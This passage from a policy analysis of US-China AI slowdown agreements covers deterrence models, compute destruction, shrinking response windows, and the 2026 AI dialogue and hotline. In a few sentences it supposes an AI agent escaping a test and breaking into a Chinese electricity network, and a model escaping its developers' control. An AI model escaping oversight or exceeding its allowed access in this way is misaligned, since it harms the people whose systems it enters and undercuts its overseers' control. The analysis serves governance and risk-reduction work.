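Trade penalties also hurt companies in the country that imposes them. Nvidia has successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out. A violator could expect similar lobbying against any treaty penalty that lasted. China also makes some of its own AI chips, which weakens the threat to cut off its supply.

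Resuming development is the most believable threat, because a state that has lost faith in its rival would want to do it anyway. The threat deters cheating only if the breach is detected in time, and carrying it out ends the agreement for everyone. Governments might therefore agree on partial steps, such as letting the injured side raise its training limit by the amount of the violation until inspectors confirm that the breach has ended.

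Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. They see MAIM as a route to a treaty, because states that can already threaten each other's projects have a reason to set up inspections and avoid attacking by mistake.

### Why Plan A's authors fear an open breakdown more than secret cheating

One Plan A author estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken in its first ten years, or nearly 7 per cent a year. A second puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the work done under the deal, or coming close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20 per cent. The second author expects a breakdown to turn out slightly better on average than a successful secret project, but considers it the greater risk overall because it is more likely.

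A secret project has to work with whatever chips it can hide, which Plan A estimates at around 0.5 per cent of the world's compute in the middle case for China. A government that openly leaves the agreement could keep its whole industry and the results of years of permitted research, including methods that regulators had banned. In several of the failure scenarios in Plan A, the monitors work, but regulators defer too much to companies, or a leader decides to race ahead and dares other countries to intervene.

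Forethought points out that the chips companies keep adding under Plan A would also speed up a renewed race.

### Destroying the chips

Plan A proposes to deter a breach through mutually assured compute destruction. Nearly all new American data centres would be in Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If the United States broke the deal, China could stop sending the messages and attack the data centres in Mongolia.

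The locations are meant to make a battle over the chips less likely. American forces could not hold a site in Mongolia against China, so the Americans would destroy their chips as they left to keep China from taking them. The Chinese would do the same in Canada. Each country would then fall back on a smaller reserve in "cold storage", sized to match the balance of computing power before the deal. If the scheme worked, neither government would gain by seizing the other's data centres, and the race would restart with far fewer chips.

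Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with interests of their own, and that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make anyone safer. It would be hard to persuade either parliament to host another power's most important military target.

Forethought raises three further problems. The victim would have to detect the breach very quickly, because an intelligence explosion might be over within a few days. Meanwhile, the violator could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitors. The victim would then have to destroy the chips before the violator could disable the off-switches, send troops or copy its models to another site. A third AI power would make this harder. If only China could reach some European data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

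Forethought worries most about whether the victim would choose to carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. If the United States violated Plan A, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because it would lose its own in return.

The planned reserves give China another reason to hesitate before enforcing the deal. By Forethought's figures, in 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent, less than two to one. The cold-storage reserves would be split 80 to 8, or ten to one. That split would reassure Americans who feared losing their lead, but it would leave China much further behind if China enforced the deal. An American government that wanted its old advantage back might even welcome the destruction.

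The two countries would have to destroy data centres, chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. A president who had inherited the deal would have to order this almost at once, against the wishes of nearly every company in the country, because deliberating for even a few days could take too long.

Forethought suggests that governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat much more believable. But a false alarm could destroy much of both economies before anyone had checked the evidence. Each government would also have to trust a machine to judge a breach and use force, two of the powers that make a single overseer so hard to accept.

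## How long an agreement can hold as computing power grows

A state that discovers a breach can answer it only if there is still time. Let *q* be the chance of timely detection. If cheating gains *G* when nobody catches it in time and costs *L* when somebody does, the agreement deters it only if

*q* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

In the first worked example with two rival states, the prize *G* was 1 and the loss *L* was 2, which gave the threshold of one in three. If *G* rose to 18 and *L* stayed at 2, the threshold would be 90 per cent.

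Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises an early model by Dresher. 

In Dresher's game, an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the other side can count them. Suppose there is one visit in two months. A cheat can wait through the first month, then break the rules in the second only if the visit has already happened, so the inspector never catches it. If the cheat could not tell when the inspector had visited, the same visit would catch a breach half the time.

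### A leader, a follower and their chips

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how the time available for a response changes during a pause. A leader and a follower six months behind it both stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. Either could secretly start again. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering behind machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equations describe the contest, with time *t* in months:

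- Compute: *K* = *K*₀eᵍᵗ
- The leader's progress: d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)
- The follower's progress: d*f*/d*t* = *a* × √(*K*/*K*₀) × *φ*(*f*)/*φ*(0) + *δ*(*F* − *f*)

In the first equation, compute grows exponentially, and Gan sets *g* so that it doubles every six months. In the second, *F* is the leader's capability, *x* is the share of its compute used to make AI more capable, and *φ* is the productivity of research. Productivity rises tenfold as *F* goes from 0 to 1, because better AI helps with research. Because of the square root, four times as much compute only doubles the speed of progress.

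The follower, whose capability is *f*, progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. The speed of its research starts at a level set by *a* and grows with compute. Diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month, about 10.6 per cent in the example, and at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

### Why the lead lasts, and why time still runs out

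If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, because it has less left to copy as it catches up. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, suppose the follower starts six steps behind and advances one step a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. When it has closed half the gap, diffusion supplies only 0.4 steps a month. With one step to go, diffusion supplies about 0.13, so the follower advances at a third of its original speed.

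In this version, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*, where *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. With *u* = 4 and *δ* = 0.133, the catch-up time is about 12 months.

Both countries can keep installing chips during a pause on capability. After two years, each has 16 times as much compute, so the follower's own research would run four times as fast if it restarted. That cuts *u* to 1 and the catch-up time to about 5.2 months; Gan's full model gives 5.74 months. The leader then has less than half as long to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

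### What the two countries will pay for monitoring

Gan then adds a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and its rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so the inspection condition requires a detection chance of 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent.

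In the model, monitors discover a breach at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. Their chance of finding it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. Deterrence requires a chance of only about 32 per cent, which is reached when *mw* is 0.383, so a low rate of discovery is enough. With a 12-month window, the required rate is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

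Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring that yields *m* findings a month, and gains 1.5 from cooperating, so neither will pay for more than 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Findings needed per month | Gain left after paying for monitoring |
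|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | −0.30 |

The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would agree to pay for the inspections. Gan varies the assumptions to see how much the date changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
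|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. Gan finds that lowering the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens it to 3.45 months. The limit of 31.8 months then comes from the proposed three-year pause, because after 31.8 months the scheduled restart would arrive before a cheat could catch up.

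A follower with as much compute as the leader would close the six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, though, 4.4 months would be long enough for an agreement to start.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The inputs for the race come largely from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, whose writers spent most of a week on their proposals. They judged that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

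The six-month lag looks reasonable, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 12-month catch-up time is much harder to check, because the leader has never halted.

China's share of the world's chips gives some reason to doubt it. In Gan's example, the follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so China has roughly 14 per cent as much as the United States. If Chinese researchers use chips as productively as Americans do, the square-root rule implies that they would work at 37 per cent of the American speed. In Gan's results for followers on either side of that figure, cooperation ends at month 2.5 or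 month 8.

The result also depends on what counts as a decisive breakout. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. But in the same model, a leader that waits out the whole three-year pause while the follower cheats still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. The main result therefore holds only if temporary superiority is useful in itself, perhaps for sabotage or coercion, and not just as a way to reach the top first.

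Deterrence is a weaker standard than many governments would want. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that attempted a breakout would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would accept in the example.

The threat to restart must also be credible. If a race were as dangerous as Gan's simulations suggest, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race against it. Safety research makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

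In the model, monitoring costs money but exposes no secrets, so the model omits the main obstacle that Coe and Vaynman identified. Suppose each country loses 0.3 from the secrets that inspectors expose, whether or not anyone cheats. That leaves at most 1.2 of the gain from cooperation to pay for monitoring. The critical window rises to 8.6 months, and the agreement lasts until month 12 instead of month 18.9.

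The model also assumes that every reported violation is real. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspection games that allow for false alarms as well as missed violations, and both matter for AI. If each country's monitors wrongly reported a violation once every five years on average, a three-year pause would have only a 30 per cent chance of passing without a false alarm.

Even when all the conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt, so each government will still hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

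### A five-year pause

Plan A's pause would last from about 2035 to 2040. If compute kept doubling every six months, the response window in Gan's example would shrink to about 3.5 months after three years and 2.0 months after four. It would be about 1.2 months at the last point when a breakout could still succeed before the scheduled restart. At that point, both countries would pay for enough monitoring only if it cost about a sixth as much as in the example.

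A fixed inspection standard would fail well before that. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to detect any breakout within a year, which is roughly fast enough on the first day. A follower that cheats at month 12 catches up in 8.61 months, so inspectors who detected it after ten months would meet the standard but be too late. Negotiators would need to set a deadline that shortened every year, or schedule an earlier restart.

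Plan A differs from the example in two important ways. Its compute grows more slowly during the pause, which helps. But both countries develop up to the same ceiling and publish their algorithms, so neither has much of a lead to protect it. Between equals, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. Gan therefore asks how long it would take to build a lead big enough to be decisive. If that lead is *D* months of full-speed progress at the start of the period, cooperation is supportable for

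ln[(eᵞᴰ − 1) ÷ (eᵞʷ − 1)] ÷ *γ* months,

where *w* is now the critical window and *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. With *D* = 12 and the example's other values, the answer is 12.4 months. If a six-month lead is decisive, an agreement between equals can't start.

Forethought quotes a supplement to Plan A in which world compute grows by 26 to 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040. It also reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Gan's square-root rule implies that it would be only 3.2 times as fast. The table applies the formula to both assumptions about speed, keeping *D* at 12 months and the critical window at 6.89 months.

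| Yearly growth in compute | Months of cooperation, square-root rule | Months of cooperation, fivefold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 26 per cent (Plan A, slowest) | 60 | 44 |
| 58 per cent (Plan A, middle) | 32 | 23 |
| 100 per cent (Plan A, fastest) | 22 | 17 |
| 150 per cent (recent growth in chip sales) | 17 | 13 |
| 300 per cent (Gan's example) | 12 | 10 |

An agreement can hold for a full five years only with the slowest growth and the gentler rule. The fourth row is based on Epoch AI's finding that newly sold computing capacity doubles about every nine months, and on the assumption that the total stock grows at the same rate.

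These figures are based on a fixed monitoring cost, which may be too pessimistic for Plan A, since inspectors would have had several years of practice before the pause began. Halving the cost would extend the 22 months in the table to about 48. A five-year pause is possible, but only if the two governments slow chip production, make monitoring much cheaper, or both.

### Freezing the supply of chips

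If both countries stopped adding chips on the first day of the pause, the follower in Gan's main example would need about 15 months to catch up, more than twice the critical window, and that time would no longer shrink. If they waited two years before freezing the supply, the catch-up time would settle at about 6.6 months, slightly shorter than the critical window.

A freeze on chips would not stop algorithms from becoming more efficient. The slowest gains that Barnett cites are threefold a year. If a cheat could use all of them, they would affect its research about four-fifths as much as Gan's fourfold yearly growth in compute. A lasting freeze would therefore need limits on research too, as would a lasting limit on training.

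Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new data centres and chip factories, then letting AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave less idle compute for anyone to misuse if the agreement collapsed. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* suggests that limiting compute might also be easier to enforce than limiting algorithms.

The drawback is that software progress may be more dangerous than hardware progress. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, but if they have fewer chips they may turn to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. To make leaked software less useful to secret projects, Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work well only at a large scale, and designing legitimate software to run badly on the kinds of chip a secret project is likely to have.

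Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but prefers to freeze chips first because that choice is easier to reverse. If software progress proved too hard to control, governments could build more data centres, though this would take time. If they built the data centres first and then could not monitor them well enough, they would have to destroy some of the world's most valuable property.

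## Hotlines, dialogues and parallel safety rules

Governments would need years to negotiate chip counts or a freeze on new data centres. In the meantime, rivals can take steps that nobody has to verify. They can set up an emergency hotline, compare ways of testing models, declare what they will not do, and adopt domestic safety rules they would want anyway. The United States and China took some of these steps in 2026. These steps require little trust because each government gives up very little, but for the same reason they would not stop a government that had decided to race.

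### A teletype line and a rule for warships

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. The line, later called the "red telephone", carried written messages by teletype, which gave officials time to translate and think. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship, not to join the fighting.

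Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet captains who shadowed each other's ships had to keep clear, signal their intentions and avoid mock attacks. The two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and it needed no inspectors because each side's captains could see when the other side broke the rules.

AI incidents can be harder to interpret. Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese electricity company's network. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that, with so little trust between the major powers, one of them could easily mistake such an event for deliberate escalation.

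A phone call could help even if the caller might be lying. Suppose Chinese officials at first think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect the Americans to call within the hour after 80 per cent of accidents, and to call with a false excuse after 20 per cent of attacks. A call would then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to 20 per cent, while silence would raise it to 80 per cent. Silence therefore looks more suspicious once a hotline exists. If attackers made excuses as often as honest officials called, a call would not change the estimate unless the caller also gave details that Chinese engineers could check against their own logs.

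If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control but stayed inside the laboratory, Washington would learn of the accident only if Beijing chose to report it, and the report might reveal what the laboratory was building.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries but none in China, use Mythos to strengthen their defences. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) calls this announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks on AI.

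President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart intergovernmental talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked about the plan, but the US government had published no statement of its own when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared.

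The two governments announced further measures at a three-day summit in Washington in September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and a statement from China's State Council list nearly the same two, a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

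| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on best practices, to keep models away from non-state actors (Bessent) | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
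| Shenzhen, November | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI (Bessent) | The two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xi) |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the dialogue is not limited to systems that surpass humans. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese statement used "AI" throughout. The difference is small, but officials who have not agreed on a name for the subject probably have not agreed on which incidents count either. Berkowitz found it unclear how serious an incident would have to be to count, or what each side would tell the other.

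None of these statements announces a treaty on AI, so claims that the two countries have signed one are unfounded. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel and notes that China's one-page statement gave few details.

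### "Any" decision or only "major" ones

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the promise: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

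A rule that humans must be involved in any decision is different from one that covers only major operations. A ship's defences may fire automatically at an incoming missile because a sailor would be too slow, which would break the first rule but not the second. "Involved" is just as loose, since it covers both an officer who studies the evidence for ten minutes and one who has two seconds to press a button.

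The official Chinese account does not confirm the understanding that Bessent described. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, but the report does not mention military decisions or a signed text. Xi may well have agreed to the understanding, but an American official's television interview is weak evidence of what a Chinese commander has to do. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

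Nobody can check it either. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not, and an operator could switch between the two settings with a software update. Inspectors would have to examine command systems that armed forces guard more closely than almost anything else.

The precedent for declarations of this kind is from Lima in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this as a good model because neither government's restraint depended on the other's. Each already wanted to keep humans in charge, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. This approach works for nuclear launches because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war, but it is less reassuring for a battle between drone swarms, where the side that waits for a human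 may lose.

Chinese experts also see limits to what declarations can cover. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, partly because AI might be useful there. It proposes that the two countries look for red lines both can accept, while scholars and retired officers continue the discussion unofficially.

### The November session

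The dialogue promised for November may not have taken place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first session would be held and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department responsible (华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Reuters report of that speech, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), gives no date for a session.

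As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the promised "exchange" took place, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention one. The September wording is loose enough that either government could count the presidents' own conversation, but a few minutes between two leaders is not the technical discussion that Bessent described.

The two sides had talked about AI in September, shortly before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, people close to the Chinese negotiators said that there had been too little time to go into detail and that both countries planned to discuss specific problems in November.

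The article suggests three topics for the agenda. First, the two governments would agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. Second, they would decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. Third, they would make room for other countries' views. The second topic goes well beyond the September statements, because penalties would make reporting mandatory. That would raise the question of how to detect unreported incidents.

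### Who would answer the call

Asia Society's analysis attributes slow progress partly to an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand frontier models have little power over them and those with power lack the expertise. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows most about testing models but cannot stop a release. Its new director lasted four days in April before the White House forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic. The president listens to Bessent, but the Treasury has a small staff and little experience with AI. In China, several ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake, and none has clear responsibility for judging the risks of frontier models.

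If an AI model escaped in Shanghai, the official who answered the phone in Washington might have to find one agency to explain the problem and another to respond to it.

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel lapsed after the change of president in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials who steered the talks towards trade. Asia Society thinks both delegations were too diplomatic and lacked people who knew frontier models well. The two accounts disagree about the American team, but both suggest that the next American team should include people whose job is testing models.

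The countries may also have wanted different things from the earlier talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them mostly as a way to stabilise relations, rather like climate talks, while the United States treated them as a matter of national security.

Asia Society suggests starting with biological and nuclear misuse, because neither government wants terrorists to get help from a chatbot. The US nuclear security agency has been running classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, so it would have relevant work to discuss. Cybersecurity would be more awkward to discuss, since each country suspects the other of breaking into its networks.

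### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Sheehan doubts that binding agreements are possible at present. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country adopts safety measures because it believes they serve its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments would meet to share some of what they learn, such as ways to test whether a model can design a pathogen or evade its operators.

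Sharing tests is risky, because learning how to detect a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. Sheehan would weigh each method's effect on safety against its effect on capability. If a method made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Washington should want even its adversaries to use it. This rule is sensible, but nobody can measure either percentage very well, and officials who guard secrets will usually give higher estimates of the capability gain.

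Sheehan also thinks the United States could learn from China, which has spent four years registering and testing models without dramatically slowing innovation. He would not copy Chinese controls on speech. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, similarly argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

The meetings would also help each side judge how seriously the other takes a risk. An American official cannot rely on a Chinese official's promise to test for dangerous abilities, but an hour of technical questions may show whether anyone in Beijing has thought about how to run such tests. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions.

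Suppose a country gains *B* from adopting a safety rule, but loses *L* in ground to its rival if the rival does not adopt a similar one. If the chance that the rival does is *p*, adopting the rule is worthwhile when *B* > (1 − *p*)*L*. With *B* = 10, confidence in the rival matters only if *L* is at least 10, because with a smaller *L* the rule is worthwhile even if the rival is certain not to follow.

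| Lost ground if the rival doesn't follow (*L*) | Confidence needed (*p*) | What might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | Nothing, because the rule pays by itself |
| 25 | More than 60 per cent | Regular talks and published national rules |
| 200 | More than 95 per cent | Inspections or other reliable checks |

Testing whether a model can help with bioweapons probably belongs in the top row. Delaying a release by a few weeks might belong in the middle. For a government that expects superintelligence to bring dominance, stopping short of it belongs in the bottom row, where talks would not be enough.

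MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the dialogue to technical problems that both sides recognise, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable models in critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to stop publishing its models' weights. They cite others who want more from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, would seek constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo would have the two governments define red lines.

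Sheehan and the Brookings writers agree that China should not be able to trade safety measures for American chips. Sheehan would walk away from talks that involved such a trade, because a government that tests its models only as a favour will test them badly. But it may be difficult to keep the subjects apart when the same American official leads the talks on both trade and AI. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres.

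### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

Many people who build frontier AI think that talks and national testing are not enough. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The ability to slow down requires some way of knowing that others are slowing down too.

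In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed an American law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. The law would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

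The United States could pass such a law alone, which makes it a parallel rule, but the waiting period would shrink the American lead over China. Epoch AI puts China's average lag at seven months. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, two waits of 90 days would use up most of that lead, and a third would use up the rest. This estimate is pessimistic because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and would have less to copy during each wait. Even so, the risk of losing the lead explains why a senator might support the testing requirements but reject the wait.

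Bessent has argued that the United States cannot pause because China will not. In November he added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump is even more doubtful about rules. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies write rules to suit themselves.

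Bessent's argument is a good one against stopping alone but a less persuasive one against seeking a joint pause, because it rests on a prediction about China that the United States could test by making an offer. Nothing China has published this year shows that it would accept. But its government has asked for coordination on safety in every round of talks, and because China is behind, it would lose less than the United States by agreeing to stop.

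### The case that China would cheat

Some American critics see China's interest in AI agreements as the best reason to avoid them. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Beijing would sign and then cheat. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. The paper cites China's record on trade agreements and German and Soviet behaviour under earlier arms treaties. China is also behind in frontier models and the hardware that runs them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down.

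They also think arms control is the wrong way to frame the problem, partly because the same AI model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. In their view, the competition is for chips, factories, energy and talented people, and the best way to counter a sophisticated AI is with a better one.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument is convincing against a ban that relies on promises, but weaker against an agreement with checks on compliance. They treat computing time as impossible to inspect or limit, but experimenters can already distinguish training from other work, at least on single chips, by measuring the current a chip draws. The difficulty they describe mainly concerns how people use a finished model, which a limit on large training runs would not need to resolve.

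Most of their case does not apply to a hotline or a national testing rule, because neither gives China anything to cheat on. The exception is their example of Atoms for Peace, an American programme that spread nuclear technology and training for civilian use after 1953. Some of both ended up in weapons programmes. Officials who share methods of testing AI could make the same mistake, which is a reason to share the general design of tests first and keep the detailed tests secret.

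Chinese officials also complain about American motives. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that on 16 November, after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, Mao Ning said nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive groups. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role but remains willing to talk to Washington directly. Dodge and Hochberg read such proposals as an attempt to write the rules. They may be partly right, but a country that cannot buy the best chips or use Mythos to find security flaws in its own software would object to exclusive groups whether or not it planned to cheat.

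### A start on verification or a substitute for it

Cold War communication agreements did not prevent stricter ones, but they did not lead to them quickly or steadily. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline weeks before the partial test ban of 1963, which had no inspectors. They later signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in the same week as their first limits on strategic missiles, which they checked mainly by satellite. They did not accept resident inspectors at missile plants until 1987, 24 years after the hotline.

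AI negotiators may not have 24 years. A dialogue could even delay verification if leaders used it as proof that they were dealing with the problem. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome a dialogue even if it never led to a treaty, and say the parties should not aim even for shared norms. Sheehan regards a binding agreement as a possible bonus and admits his approach may not be enough, in which case governments would have to adapt quickly. They could do that only if somebody had already developed the monitoring equipment. Neither proposal funds that work, which the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for.

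The talks could still prepare for verification if the governments chose the right topics. Inspectors would need an agreed definition of a dangerous capability, and technical offices in both capitals whose staff knew each other. The incident channel could also carry advance notice of large training runs, the weakest promise in MIRI's plan. Each of these would be useful even without a treaty, so they are easier to propose to a government that does not want a treaty.

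The channel would be the easiest to test. Operators of the Cold War hotline sent test messages every hour. American and Chinese officials could rehearse an invented AI incident every month and measure how long someone who understands the problem takes to reply. Trump and Xi could agree to this when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
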